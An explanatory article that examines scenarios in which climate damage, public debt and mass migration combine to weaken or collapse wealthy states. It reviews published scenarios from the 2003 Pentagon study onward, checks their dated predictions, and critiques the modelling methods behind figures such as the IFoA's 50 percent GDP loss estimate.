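# Collapse scenarios that combine climate damage, public debt and mass migration in wealthy countries

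## What the scenarios claim, and the terms they use

A compound scenario describes a future in which several crises happen together and affect one another. The version for wealthy countries combines climate change that makes places unlivable, public debt that governments can no longer control, and mass migration. Futurists, security analysts, actuaries and economists have written accounts of it. Some end in collapse, meaning a large, rapid and lasting loss of a society's population, output or capacity to govern.

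In the strongest version of the claim, a flood, or a season of fire and extreme heat, wrecks one region of a rich country. Businesses close, and the treasury collects less tax in the same year that it has to pay for rescue and rebuilding, so it borrows the difference. Lenders see a larger debt and expect more disasters, so they charge more interest, which leaves the government less money for hospitals and flood defenses. People from harder-hit countries arrive at the border. Residents of the damaged region, unable to insure or sell their homes, move to cities that are already short of housing. Voters facing higher taxes and reduced public services turn to parties that promise to close the border and stop spending on climate policy. The state then has less money and less public trust when the next disaster comes, so that disaster does more harm.

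The combination is essential to the claim. A heatwave on its own is unlikely to ruin an economy for even a decade, according to *Climate Change, Health and Existential Risks to Civilization*, a review of the health literature; it would need social co-factors to do that. What matters, then, is whether one trouble really produces the next. The sequence contains eight such links, each a single step of cause and effect:

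1. Warming leaves some places unable to support their residents at a cost the residents or their government can pay.
2. Inside wealthy countries, repeated damage drives out insurers and then residents.
3. A government deep in debt can lose control of it, because higher interest enlarges the debt and a larger debt raises the interest.
4. Climate damage pushes governments toward that point by lowering growth and tax receipts and raising spending.
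5. Climate damage in poorer countries sends many more people to wealthy ones.
6. Immigration on that scale costs the receiving government more than it brings in.
7. Migration and austerity (spending cuts and tax rises meant to reduce borrowing) move voters and governments toward choices that weaken the state.
8. A weakened state protects people less well and cuts emissions more slowly, so later disasters do more damage.

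Link 8 turns the chain into a feedback loop, in which an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause. Links 3 and 4 form a smaller loop, which Zenios describes in *Modelling the climate change–sovereign debt doom loop* as climate shocks and debt distress reinforcing each other.

Link 8 has its own term, derailment risk, which is the risk that coping with climate damage uses up the money and attention needed to stop the warming. *1.5°C*, a 2023 paper from the British think tank IPPR, warned of this drain on resources. Researchers at the University of Exeter and partner institutes illustrate the risk with the 2024 floods around Valencia, which killed more than 200 people. Vox, a populist party opposed to climate policy, blamed the floods on "climate fanaticism" and rose in the polls. This example is suggestive at most, since many voters there already distrusted the government. The researchers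 also describe the opposite case, in which damage prompts useful action. Their example is a type of house that survived the Los Angeles wildfires and whose low-energy design also lowers emissions.

A scenario can be unlikely even if each link in it is plausible. If each of the eight links had an 80 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all eight would hold about 17 percent of the time. Real links are not independent, since a government already paying high interest will probably handle new arrivals worse. Some versions also need fewer than eight links, because debt can become unmanageable without any migration.

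### The starting conditions

Warming, migration, and indebted and ageing states already exist, and they are much better documented than the links between them. Because the conditions are well documented, a scenario's claims about the links can seem better supported than they are. *Global Systemic Stresses* (Lawrence, Shipman and Collins, 2025) distinguishes stresses, which build up over years or decades and wear down a system's ability to recover, from triggers, which are sudden events that tip it into crisis. For example, a drought lasting several seasons is a stress, and the lightning strike that starts a fire is a trigger.

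They put the average temperature of 2024 at 1.54°C above the pre-industrial level and report that present policies lead to warming of 2.5°C to 2.9°C by the end of the century. They also cite a rise in international migrants from 150 million in 2000 to 281 million in 2020, or from 2.8 to 3.6 percent of the world's population. That count includes workers, students and families, so it doesn't measure how many people moved because of climate.

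By their figures, global public debt is about $100 trillion and heading for 100 percent of world output by the end of the decade. Economists usually express a country's debt as a debt ratio, which is government debt divided by annual gross domestic product (GDP). The ratio can rise without any new borrowing. If a country owes 100 and its GDP falls from 100 to 95, its debt ratio rises from 100 percent to about 105 percent. The primary balance is government revenue minus spending, excluding interest on the debt. It separates a government's current budget from the cost of its past borrowing. Debt is fiscally unsustainable when the ratio would keep rising indefinitely unless taxes or spending changed. Whether that happens depends on growth and interest rates as well as the primary balance.

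### Places, people and pathways

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, defines habitability as a place's ability to support human life through protection from hazards and adequate space, food and fresh water. In wealthy countries, habitability also depends on whether people can afford that protection. Much of the Netherlands lies below sea level and is habitable because the Dutch pay for dikes. Habitability loss therefore means that a place can no longer support its residents at a cost they or their government can bear, which may happen long before the place is physically unsurvivable. If two towns have the same flood risk but only one has a tax base to pay for protection, the other may become uninhabitable first.

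Terms for the movement of people cause more confusion. The IPCC uses "migration" for any movement of people, whatever its length or cause, within a country or across a border. A large count of "climate migrants" may therefore consist mostly of people who moved to the next district. Displacement covers only forced movement. Someone displaced by a flood within Spain is usually already entitled to full Spanish public services, so the move changes where the state spends money more than whom it must support. Asylum is protection that a person requests from another state. The 1951 Refugee Convention ties refugee status to a well-founded fear of persecution, so drought or flooding alone does not normally qualify. Labor migrants come for work, usually under a visa that the receiving government can grant or refuse. Each group affects a budget differently, so readers cannot estimate the total cost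 from a scenario that adds them together.

Climate studies take their assumptions about the future from standard pathways. A shared socioeconomic pathway (SSP) describes population, growth and energy use, and a representative concentration pathway (RCP) describes greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. A label such as SSP2-4.5 joins the second social pathway to gases that would trap an extra 4.5 watts per square meter by 2100. Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023), in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, reproduce the IPCC's projected warming for each, in degrees Celsius above the pre-industrial level:

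| Pathway | 2021–2040, best estimate | 2041–2060, best estimate | 2081–2100, best estimate | 2081–2100, very likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.0–1.8 |
| SSP1-2.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.3–2.4 |
| SSP2-4.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.1–3.5 |
| SSP3-7.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.8–4.6 |
| SSP5-8.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 3.3–5.7 |

The emissions pathways lead to nearly the same warming until 2040, so a scenario in which a wealthy state fails by then has to depend on how vulnerable the state is to roughly the warming already expected, rather than on high emissions. Later in the century the choice of pathway matters a great deal, and SSP5-8.5 is the disputed one. Critics object that it assumes an improbable growth in coal burning. Its defenders answer that deforestation and climate feedbacks could produce similar greenhouse gas concentrations with less coal. Lawrence and colleagues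 cite an estimate that present policies come closest to SSP2-4.5.

### Crisis, decline and collapse

Writers who warn of collapse mean different things by it. Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016) compare several definitions in *The risk of climate ruin*. The economist Robert Barro defines a disaster as a fall of 15 percent or more in a country's GDP per person over three to eight years. The world wars and the Great Depression caused most such falls in the twentieth century, and many of the affected countries kept their courts, ministries and markets throughout. The anthropologist Joseph Tainter uses a stricter definition, under which a society collapses when it rapidly loses much of its established social and political complexity, including specialized work, central control and the rule of law.

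More recent definitions also require the losses to last. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) requires fragmentation or state failure together with relatively rapid and enduring losses. Steel and colleagues define collapse as the loss of capacity, the material and organizational means of providing food, housing and security. The loss must affect most of the population and be hard to reverse, so a society has not collapsed if a better government could restore services. By that standard, the Valencia floods and every recession in a wealthy country since 1945 were crises rather than collapses.

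Decline lies between crisis and collapse. Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Polycrisis Core Model*, sorted possible worlds of 2040 and found 11 combinations of conditions that could sustain themselves. Nine were versions of what they call "Illiberal Decline", in which states survive but with poverty, inequality and authoritarian politics. One was outright collapse, in which central government has largely disappeared. The sorting rests on the team's own judgments of what causes what, so it is weak evidence of how likely each outcome is. But it does show that even researchers who expect serious trouble distinguish collapse from decline.

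Writers also disagree about how much warming would cause a collapse. Bettis and colleagues place "climate ruin" at no less than 4°C, but they report that the three leading economic models of climate change estimate a loss of only about 1 to 5 percent of world GDP at that temperature, which would not meet even Barro's test. They doubt the models because the damage functions (the formulas that turn a rise in temperature into lost output) rest on assumptions that can't yet be checked against data. Hill, in *The Climate Threat*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, objects that such models use average temperatures, while the heavy losses come at the extremes, as when a long heatwave overloads power grids and hospitals, kills crops and buckles roads at the same time. These objections are good reasons to distrust the estimate of 1 to 5 percent, but they don't provide a larger one.

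### Forecasts, scenarios and stress tests

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability, and events can prove it wrong. The fair way to test forecasts is to check a long record of them to see whether events given a 30 percent chance happened about 30 percent of the time. Nobody has such a record for the collapse of modern wealthy states, because almost none have collapsed.

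Scenarios work out what would follow if certain assumptions held. The IPCC (2023) describes them as "neither predictions nor forecasts". A scenario fails if its assumptions contradict one another, if one of them is far outside the plausible range, or if evidence contradicts one of its links, but not simply because its events never happen. Kemp and colleagues argue that very bad scenarios are worth studying because nobody can assign sound probabilities here, and one reasonable rule under such uncertainty is to rank policies by their worst outcomes. This argument supports studying collapse but gives no reason to expect it. Some authors do make forecasts. Homer-Dixon and colleagues call their self-sustaining combinations the world's most probable futures, a claim that can be tested in 2040.

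In a stress test, an analyst applies a chosen shock to a particular institution and calculates whether it would survive. Similarly, British and European Union rules, as Bettis and colleagues explain, require insurers to hold enough capital to keep the risk of ruin within a year at or below 1 in 200. In a reverse stress test, the analyst starts from the failure and works out what events would cause it. A stress test's result is less credible if past shocks as large as the imagined one did far less harm, or if changing one uncertain assumption would reverse it.

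Two exercises on public debt show that much of the result depends on the size of climate damages, the least certain input. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) found that expected costs for its sample of countries rose by 0.25 percent of GDP in a mild case and by up to 3 percent in a severe one. Bruegel's *Climate change could trigger debt crises* followed countries' debt along two pathways, with no adaptation. Under large damages, the debt ratio rose indefinitely in the median simulation for every country except Finland and Italy. Under small damages, debt fell in every country except Brazil and India, even at the 75th percentile, a path worse than three quarters of the simulations.

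### Why wealthy states are a special case

Most places that already have both extreme heat and weak government are poor. Kemp and colleagues mapped the areas likely to have an average annual temperature above 29°C around 2070 and found a striking overlap with today's unstable states. Wealthy countries are mostly outside those areas, and what happened in a poor state after a drought may not happen in a rich one.

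Wealthy states can pay for sea walls, cooling and rebuilding. Many borrow in a currency that their own central bank issues, and that bank can buy government bonds to hold down interest rates, though this risks inflation. Euro area members have less of this protection because they share a central bank that they cannot direct. Wealthy states also control their borders more closely than poor ones, and distance keeps most displaced people from reaching them.

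But wealthy countries also have more to lose in exposed places. Hill counts more than 1,700 American military installations in coastal areas that rising seas and extreme weather threaten or could threaten. Lawrence and colleagues cite figures that put the worldwide cost of natural catastrophes in 2024 at $320 billion, of which insurers covered $140 billion and households, firms and governments bore the rest.

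Wealthy states have also promised pensions and health care to aging populations while their workforces shrink, so much of their future revenue is already committed. Lawrence and colleagues point out that strict border controls keep young workers out of the countries that most need them, and that migration is generally a net economic benefit for receiving societies. They attribute the strain mainly to the political reaction. If they are right, link 6 is weak, the scenario depends mostly on link 7, and a government that closes its border to protect its finances may damage them.

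## Written scenarios, from a 2003 Pentagon study to 2026

In 2003 the Pentagon's internal think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, asked two consultants to imagine a sudden change in the climate and work out how it would affect American security. The study cost about $100,000, the Associated Press reported in February 2004. In its scenario, one of the earliest and best known of its kind, wealthy countries freeze. Later writers replaced the cold with heat but kept the hunger abroad and the guarded border at home. Public debt gets little space in any of these scenarios.

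### How the crises begin

Schwartz and Randall (2003), in *An Abrupt Climate Change Scenario and Its Implications*, based their scenario's weather on an event 8,200 years ago, when Greenland cooled by about 5°F (3°C). Northern Europe is mild partly because salty, dense water sinks in the North Atlantic and draws warm water north from the tropics. In the scenario, melting ice and heavier rain dilute the salt, and this circulation begins to collapse in 2010. Within ten years northern Europe is up to 6°F (3.3°C) colder and has nearly 30 percent less rain. Drought lasts the whole decade around the big population centers of Europe and eastern North America, and crop yields fall by 10 to 25 percent. Five or six regions grow most of the world's surplus grain, so when several of them have bad harvests at once, the others can't make up the shortfall.

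Schwartz and Randall base their next step, from hunger to war, on the archaeologist Steven LeBlanc, who argues that people always raid when the alternative is starving. The journalist Gwynne Dyer makes almost the same claim in *Climate Wars*, a 2008 book for general readers. *Dyer's Convincing Global Warming Vision* (Harper's, 2010) quotes his version, "People always raid before they starve." But Schwartz and Randall also report LeBlanc's view that modern states have made war less deadly and have used administration, technology and international rules to support more people. This view fits a wealthy state better than his claim about raiding does, because such a state has reserves and can usually outbid others for food. Schwartz and Randall assume in their scenario that it would no longer hold after a sudden shock.

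Two Washington think tanks directed the next large American exercise, *The Age of Consequences*, which was about warming. Campbell, Gulledge and colleagues (2007) wrote it for national security planners and looked thirty years ahead because a new weapons system takes about that long to get from design to the battlefield. In their expected case, the world is 1.3°C warmer in 2040 than in 1990, and in their severe case, 2.6°C warmer. In their catastrophic case, warming reaches 5.6°C by 2100, with two meters of sea level rise.

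Gulledge, the climate scientist who built the three cases, got the two worse ones by doubling the climate models' average result, because the models left out feedbacks such as greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost. He wrote that such a rate of warming seemed highly unlikely over thirty years, and it still does. The world had warmed by roughly half a degree before 1990, so the severe case means about 3°C above the pre-industrial level by 2040. The IPCC's best estimate for mid-century is 2.4°C even on its highest emissions pathway. The expected case, at about 1.8°C, is much closer to the present course.

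In Spratt and Dunlop's *Existential climate-related security risk* (2019), warming reaches 3°C ten years later, in 2050. They wrote for Breakthrough, a climate think tank in Melbourne, and wanted security agencies to lead an emergency program of emissions cuts. In their scenario, global emissions peak in 2030. They take 2.4°C of warming by 2050 from a published projection and add 0.6°C for feedbacks that they believe the models understate. By then, 55 percent of the world's people live with more than 20 days a year of heat "beyond the threshold of human survivability". That phrase is too strong, because a 2017 study by Mora and colleagues, which they list among their sources, based its threshold on the weather during past heatwaves that killed people and found that about 30 percent of the world's population already lived with 20 such days a year.

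John Knight, an emeritus professor of economics at Oxford, describes a scenario that requires much less warming. *The Coming Economic, Social, and Political Apocalypse?* (Knight 2022) assumes warming of 1.8°C to 2.4°C by 2100, the range that governments' promises then implied. Drought and flood destroy livelihoods in poor countries, whose governments lose revenue when they most need it, and some of those states fail. People move first to the cities and then abroad, where earlier emigrants make it easier for others to follow. Knight admits that climate damage gives people a stronger reason to leave but takes away the money for the journey. He expects mostly the better-off to reach rich countries, yet still thinks a "flood" of migrants is plausible. He doesn't estimate its size, so the scenario depends on how far help from earlier emigrants makes up for lost income.

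### What becomes of wealthy states

In Schwartz and Randall's scenario, the United States, with its varied farmland, money and energy, survives without catastrophic losses. Together with Australia, it builds what they call a defensive fortress. It breaks the 1944 treaty that guarantees Mexico water from the Colorado River, and by 2020 the Department of Defense is managing the borders and refugees from the Caribbean and Europe. Europe does far worse. Scandinavians move south in 2012 and meet resistance from the rest of the European Union (EU), wealthy Europeans leave for America from 2015, and by 2030 nearly a tenth of Europe's population has moved to a different country. Few other scenarios describe migration by citizens of rich countries.

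The image of the fortress is older than the Pentagon study. The Global Scenario Group, a research team that the Stockholm Environment Institute convened in 1995, described a future called "Fortress World". In it, inequality and environmental damage threaten general disorder, and the powerful respond by retreating into protected enclaves and controlling the poor majority outside by force. In the group's companion scenario, "Breakdown", that response fails. Fortress World is therefore a kind of survival, but the rich countries lose their democracy. Neither public debt nor a particular amount of warming is the decisive cause.

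Dyer's *Climate Wars* contains eight scenarios set between the 2010s and 2175, according to *My 2008 'Climate Book of the Year'*, a review by the geographer Mike Hulme. In the one for 2029, the United States has sealed its Mexican border with land mines and automatic weapons (Publishers Weekly) after taking in millions of people fleeing starvation (Kirkus Reviews). The EU has collapsed by 2045, in a world 2.8°C warmer than in 1990 according to Jenkins (2019), a review also titled *Climate Wars*. In the publisher's description, northern Europe and Canada can still feed themselves, while the United States loses much of its cropland.

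Leon Fuerth, a former national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, wrote the severe scenario for Campbell and colleagues, which gives the fullest account of a rich country failing from within. Insurers and mortgage lenders are the first to start changing where people can live on the coast. The government plans huge sea walls, then gives up most of them and defends only the most valuable places. After a certain point, people may leave suddenly. Storms hit whole regions so often that the federal disaster agency can't cope, and Washington leaves more of the cost to the states. Efforts to stop illegal immigration divide the country. In Europe, governments can hold back migrants from Africa only with a near-blockade, and some suspend ordinary legal rights.

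Fuerth's chapter isn't careful about timing. He cites a model in which New York's hundred-year flood comes every four years after another meter of sea level rise, but the severe case assumes only about half a meter of rise by 2040. The chapter also goes further on conflict than the research reviewed in the same volume. In his scenario, Egypt clashes with its neighbors over the Nile, and the volume's summary calls armed conflict over such resources likely. But an earlier chapter reports that researchers at Oregon State University found that war between states was no more likely where water was scarce.

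In Knight's scenario, rich countries respond with a mixture of help and rejection, and rejection grows as the costs become clearer. He predicts stronger barriers at land and sea borders and sharp limits on the right to claim asylum. Countries without well-rooted democratic institutions come under pressure to give the state authoritarian powers. He treats Germany, which took in about a million refugees in 2015 and 2016, as the exception. Foreign nationals rose from 7 percent of its population in 2014 to 10 percent in 2019, but Knight judged that integration had mostly succeeded and that voters had shown little discontent.

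The US National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for American leaders, published five scenarios in *Global Trends 2040* in 2021. In one, "Tragedy and Mobilization", climate damage leads to a global food catastrophe in the early 2030s. The EU and China then lead a coalition that helps poorer countries and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels. Unusually, the crisis strengthens cooperation among states, which weakens the feedback loop. The report discusses migration and rising national debt as pressures of the next two decades, but it doesn't link them with climate damage in a single chain of causes.

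### Migration as threat and as remedy

Recent popular versions center on migration. The Australian science writer Julian Cribb expects "the greatest upheaval in all human history", with most of the migrants coming from the tropics. In *Here comes the Human Tsunami*, Cribb (2026) says that more than 420 million people are already on the move, adding 304 million international migrants to 124 million refugees and other displaced people. The 304 million are people living outside their home country, many of whom moved decades ago, and they already include refugees who crossed a border. Cribb notes that just over half of the 124 million are still in their own country.

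Cribb's projection has a similar fault. He writes that the number has more than doubled since 2000 and that a straight line would more than double it again by 2050. But a straight line adds the same amount each year, which would raise the number from 420 million to about 620 million. He calls 1.2 billion conservative only after adding failing food systems, state collapse and possible nuclear war. He does not list debt as a cause.

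The British writer Gaia Vince argues that the same mass movement could be the remedy. In *Nomad Century* (2022) she proposes that governments plan for very large numbers of people to leave the hottest regions, and build or expand cities in the north to receive them. Northern countries are aging and need workers, so she thinks an orderly move could benefit both sides. Vince accepts links 1 and 5 of the chain, on habitability and migration to wealthy states, but rejects link 6, that immigrants cost more than they bring in. Her plan is weakest at link 7, because voters would have to agree to it.

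Knight offers some arithmetic on the size of Europe's need, but it contains a mistake. He expects the EU's population to fall to 333 million by 2100, with 183 million of working age. That is 55 percent, against 65 percent in 2020. He calculates that 37 million working-age migrants over 80 years would restore the old share. They would raise it only to about 59 percent, because each migrant adds to the total population as well as to the workforce. The correct number *x* satisfies

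(183 + *x*) / (333 + *x*) = 0.65,

which gives about 96 million people, or 1.2 million a year. Even that leaves out the fact that the migrants will grow old and may have children. The EU's net immigration has been higher than 1.2 million in several recent years, so the rate is possible, but Knight's figure makes the political task look much smaller than it is.

### Checking the dates

Schwartz and Randall attached years to their events, and most of those years have passed.

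| Year | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | A storm breaks the Dutch levees and makes The Hague unlivable | The Dutch closed their storm barrier near Rotterdam against a November surge, and the defenses held |
| 2010 | Floating Arctic ice is mostly gone in summer | More than 4 million square kilometers remained |
| 2010–2020 | The Atlantic circulation collapses and Europe cools by 6°F | The circulation kept running and Europe warmed |
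| 2012–2020 | Scandinavians, Germans and Dutch move south | In 2015 more than a million asylum seekers came to Europe, many of them heading north to Germany |
| 2018 | Russia joins the EU | Russia had annexed Crimea in 2014, and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022 |
| 2018 | The United States forms a security alliance with Canada and Mexico | The United States put tariffs on their steel |
| 2020 | Threats to supply push up the price of oil | The pandemic made the price collapse |
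| 2022 | France and Germany skirmish over the Rhine | Drought left the river too low for fully loaded barges, and nobody fought |
| 2025 | The EU nears collapse, and China has a civil war | Neither happened |

The authors reply that they never made a forecast. They wrote that their scenario was "not the most likely" and that they wanted to dramatize what climate change could do to an unprepared society. Randall called it "an unlikely event" in an interview with the newspaper group Knight Ridder (Borenstein 2004, *U.S.: Climate change could cause global woe*). Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had ordered the study, said that much of it was "still speculation" (AFP 2004, *Pentagon downplays report on climate change that it commissioned*). His spokesman told the Associated Press that the study had not fully met Marshall's needs and would not go to the defense secretary.

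Much of the press ignored these warnings. Democracy Now!'s *Now The Pentagon Tells Bush* (2004), drawing on a story in the London *Observer*, reported that the Pentagon predicted a "Siberian" climate for Britain by 2020 and the sinking of major European cities.

The reply is partly fair, but Schwartz told Borenstein that the events could play out in the next five to 15 years, which meant by 2019. He also compared the study to earlier planning for the end of the Soviet Union and for terrorists crashing planes into the World Trade Center. Both of those scenarios came true, but they are little evidence for his method without a count of the ones that didn't. The study's assumptions were also weak. The scientists whom the authors consulted had warned them that such changes would probably affect only a few regions and might be considerably smaller. The missed dates show that a collapse of the Atlantic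 circulation by 2010 was a poor basis for a story about the following decade, but they don't show that the circulation is safe.

Other writers make the same disclaimer, but not all do so consistently. Campbell and colleagues ask readers not to cite their cases as predictions. According to INDY Week's review of *Climate Wars*, Dyer describes his scenarios as examples of possible political crises, though the reviewer thought the one set in India in 2036 had already failed. Global News reported that Spratt and Dunlop were offering a potential outcome, not a prediction, but in their paper they call the future they describe "probable". Knight says his account is "entirely predictive", then says it need not come to pass.

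Some of the political changes in these scenarios happened without the climate damage that was supposed to cause them. Breakthrough's *The Third Degree* calls the 2007 scenario prescient about major social and political events of the following decade. Europe reacted against migrants after 2015, much as Fuerth had described, but the world was then only about 1°C warmer than in preindustrial times, and the largest group of arrivals was fleeing the war in Syria. Knight's example of Germany also looks weaker since the February 2025 election, when the anti-immigration party Alternative for Germany doubled its share of the vote to about 21 percent. These events support link 7, that migration can change how people vote and govern, but they are poor evidence for link 5, because war drove most of the migration.

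### Borrowed conclusions and missing debt

The scenarios agree partly because their writers copy earlier ones. Spratt and Dunlop quoted a paragraph from the 2007 severe case instead of writing their own account of how states would respond to 3°C, explaining that they were providing "only a sketch". When readers disputed the result, Breakthrough reprinted the 2007 scenario as supporting evidence. The predictions of nuclear war and "outright chaos" in both documents therefore come from a single group's judgment.

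Fuerth comes closest to including debt. He writes that defense and social spending have already weakened the federal budget, and that climate costs would make the problem unmanageable without drastic tradeoffs, but he gives no figure for debt, interest or taxes. Gulledge adds that a wealthy country hit by severe damage may spend its foreign aid at home, which leaves more people abroad with reason to migrate. The usual chain lacks this connection, which would join links 4 and 5 through the budget, but nobody in the volume estimates how much aid would be lost or how many more people would move.

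| Scenario | Habitability | Public debt in wealthy states | Migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and Randall | Much of Bangladesh nearly uninhabitable; northwestern Europe like Siberia | Absent | Nearly 10 percent of Europeans move to another country by 2030 |
| Campbell and colleagues | Sea level up by 0.23 to 2 meters, depending on the case | A short passage without figures | Possibly hundreds of millions of people, and perhaps billions in the worse cases |
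| Spratt and Dunlop | Deadly heat on more than 100 days a year in parts of the tropics | Absent | More than a billion people displaced |
| Knight | Worsening drought and flood, without a threshold | Resistance from taxpayers, without figures | Up to 200 million displaced, a figure from the 2006 Stern Review |

Writers mostly emphasize what their own profession studies. Security writers concentrate on borders and war, and climate writers on where people can live. Knight is an economist, but he specializes in development and concentrates on migration. Economists who do put figures on debt, as Bruegel did, simulate government budgets. None of the four scenarios in the table puts figures on climate damage, debt and migration together, so none can show how much debt a given amount of damage or migration would add, or when a wealthy government could no longer pay.

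## How analysts model several crises at once

A writer can describe a flood leading to debt and then to closed borders without saying how strong each connection is. Analysts who want to be more exact use four main methods. They draw the connections as a diagram, assume a collapse and work backward from it, calculate the damage from one short shock, or start from the standard climate pathways.

### Drawing the connections

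In a causal loop diagram, each box represents something that can rise or fall, such as displacement or food shortages, and each arrow is a claim that one box changes another. A positive arrow means the two move in the same direction, so more warming brings more extreme weather. A negative arrow means they move in opposite directions, so more extreme weather reduces biodiversity. When the arrows form a closed loop, the analyst counts the negative ones. If the number is even, including zero, the loop amplifies the initial change, and if it is odd, the loop damps it. For example, warming reduces forest, and forest reduces warming because trees absorb carbon dioxide. Both arrows are negative, so the loop amplifies any initial warming.

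The diagram in *Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and colleagues, has 12 boxes. Global warming leads to sea level rise and extreme weather. Other boxes cover biodiversity, the services that ecosystems provide (such as pollination and clean water), shortages of food, fuel and water, and insect-borne diseases. The social boxes are displacement, economic inequality, conflict, state fragility and mortality. The diagram has no box for public debt or interest rates, so it can't show links 3, 4 or 6 of the chain, the ones that involve a government's budget.

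An analyst can choose the arrows in a diagram by asking experts or reading the research. Kemp and colleagues describe their diagram as simplified and cite a more systematic effort that used 41 studies to map how climate change and food insecurity are related to death, conflict and emigration. Arrows based on studies are better supported, but connections that are easy to study are more likely to be included. Global Tipping Points' *Key methodological advances* (2023) gives one reason some connections are hard to measure. A place may depend on distant infrastructure, so an ordinary local risk assessment would miss the danger.

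The method works best where scientists have measured how strongly one problem affects another. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025), a report by the UK's Institute and Faculty of Actuaries and university scientists, includes a feedback loop in the Amazon. Clearing trees reduces the moisture that the forest returns to the air, which reduces rain, and drought and fire then kill more trees. Warming alone would turn much of the forest into savannah at 3°C to 5°C. If people also clear 20 to 25 percent of the forest, 1.5°C to 2°C could be enough, and they have already cleared about 17 percent. An analyst who studied warming and clearing separately would badly underestimate the danger. Nobody has comparable measurements of how displacement affects state fragility in a wealthy country.

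An arrow in a causal diagram shows that one thing can cause another, but not how often it does or how strong the evidence is. To calculate the probability of a whole path, an analyst would need the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have happened. A Bayesian belief network, one of the tools that Trust and colleagues list, adds these probabilities to the diagram. For the collapse of a wealthy state, they would be guesses. Kemp and colleagues don't supply any because, in their view, even the full range of outcomes is unknown.

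### Chains and loops in numbers

Even invented numbers can show which unknowns matter most. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

| Assumption about each link | Chance that five links all hold | Chance that eight links all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent, independent | 3 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 80 percent, independent | 33 percent | 17 percent |
| 90 percent in half of possible worlds, 10 percent in the other half | 30 percent | 22 percent |

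In the first and third rows, each link holds half the time on average, but the full five-link chain is about ten times more likely in the third because its links share a cause. If half of possible worlds have weak governments, and weak government raises the chance of each link from 10 to 90 percent, the full chain has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) in those worlds and a one in 100,000 chance (0.1⁵) in the others. The average is about 30 percent. Multiplying the average chances of the links together therefore understates the risk when they share a cause. But analysts can mostly ignore the 30 percent average for a country known to have a capable government, because its risk is close to zero.

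Warming is a shared cause of crop losses in different regions. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four main maize-growing regions, which account for 87 percent of production. The chance that these regions lose more than 10 percent of their maize crop in any year rises from 7 percent at 2°C of warming to 86 percent at 4°C.

The table also covers only one route to collapse. If ten independent chains of events could each lead to the same collapse, and each had a 3 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 26 percent. This is the best arithmetical argument for worrying about long chains, but it depends on the chains being independent, and ten versions of one story about migration would count as a single chain.

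Loops need a different sum. Suppose a flood adds 1 percent of GDP to a government's debt, and the extra interest and lost tax that result add a further fraction, *g*. That addition has its own consequences, worth *g* times *g*, and so on. The additions sum to

total effect = first effect / (1 − *g*).

If *g* is 0.2, the loop adds a quarter to the first effect. If *g* is 0.8, the total is five times the first effect. If *g* is 1 or above, the debt keeps growing until something changes *g*, such as spending cuts or a central bank buying bonds. A negative *g* describes a damping loop, such as when a flood leads a town to build better defenses. If *g* is −0.5, the total is two thirds of the first effect.

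Small errors in *g* matter most when it is close to 1. If *g* is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9, the total could be anywhere from 3.3 to 10 times the first effect. The damage also depends on how fast the loop runs. If each trip takes ten years, a loop with a *g* of 0.8 multiplies the damage by 2.4 after 20 years, though it would eventually multiply it by five. If a scenario describes a "spiral" without estimating its strength or speed, readers can't tell whether the damage would be minor or disastrous.

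### Where the 50 percent loss comes from

The most quoted estimate in this field is the IFoA's, that climate change could destroy half of world GDP between 2070 and 2090. Trust, Joshi and colleagues first published it in *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023). They reached it by reverse stress testing, which starts from an assumed failure. The method, which a later IFoA report credits to the economist Steve Keen, needs only three assumptions: how much warming a given amount of greenhouse gas causes, how fast the warming happens, and the temperature at which society stops functioning.

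Trust and colleagues began with the last of these and assumed that the world loses all its GDP at 4°C, 5°C or 6°C of warming. They then joined today's small losses to that total loss with an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The usual formula for such a curve is

share of GDP lost = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*T* − *m*))),

where *T* is the warming, *k* sets the steepness and *m* is the warming at which half of GDP is gone. An analyst who has chosen the temperature of ruin and the steepness has therefore already chosen the temperature for a 50 percent loss. Only the date remains to be found.

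The date comes from an estimate that the world warms by 0.3°C per decade and reaches 3°C by 2080. At that rate, warming would be about 2.7°C in 2070 and 3.3°C in 2090. That rate is close to the recent one but faster than under SSP2-4.5, the emissions pathway that present policies most resemble. On that pathway, the IPCC's best estimate reaches 2.7°C around 2090, about 20 years later than at 0.3°C per decade.

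The choice of ruin temperature has a larger effect. At 3°C of warming, the curve that ends in ruin at 6°C gives a loss of about 30 percent, and the one that ends at 4°C gives about 80 percent. Trust and colleagues acknowledge that the year depends on the chosen curve. They also suggest a milder version in which 10 or 20 percent of the economy survives. But nobody has data on the temperature at which ruin would occur.

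Their method also skips the most useful part of a reverse stress test, which is identifying the events that would cause the loss. An insurer that runs one has to find a set of events that would bankrupt it, such as two hurricanes and a market crash in the same year, and can then prepare for them. The IFoA's curve doesn't include any events, and Trust and colleagues instead invite readers to reflect on what "catastrophic chain of events" could cause such a loss. The calculation also leaves out migration and public debt.

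Later publications presented the assumption more like a finding. The web page for IFoA's *Planetary Solvency* quotes its lead author, Sandy Trust, as saying the method "shows a 50% GDP contraction" unless the world changes course. A *Planetary Solvency* report on the loss of nature (Jones, Bedenham and colleagues, 2026) says the previous year's report warned that unchecked environmental damage will likely cause a severe fall in GDP.

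### The dispute with economists

Economists have good grounds to object to the 50 percent figure, starting with the lack of evidence for it. In 2013 Robert Pindyck complained that the damage functions in his fellow economists' climate models had no basis in theory or data. His complaint applies even more strongly to a curve whose end point is an assumption.

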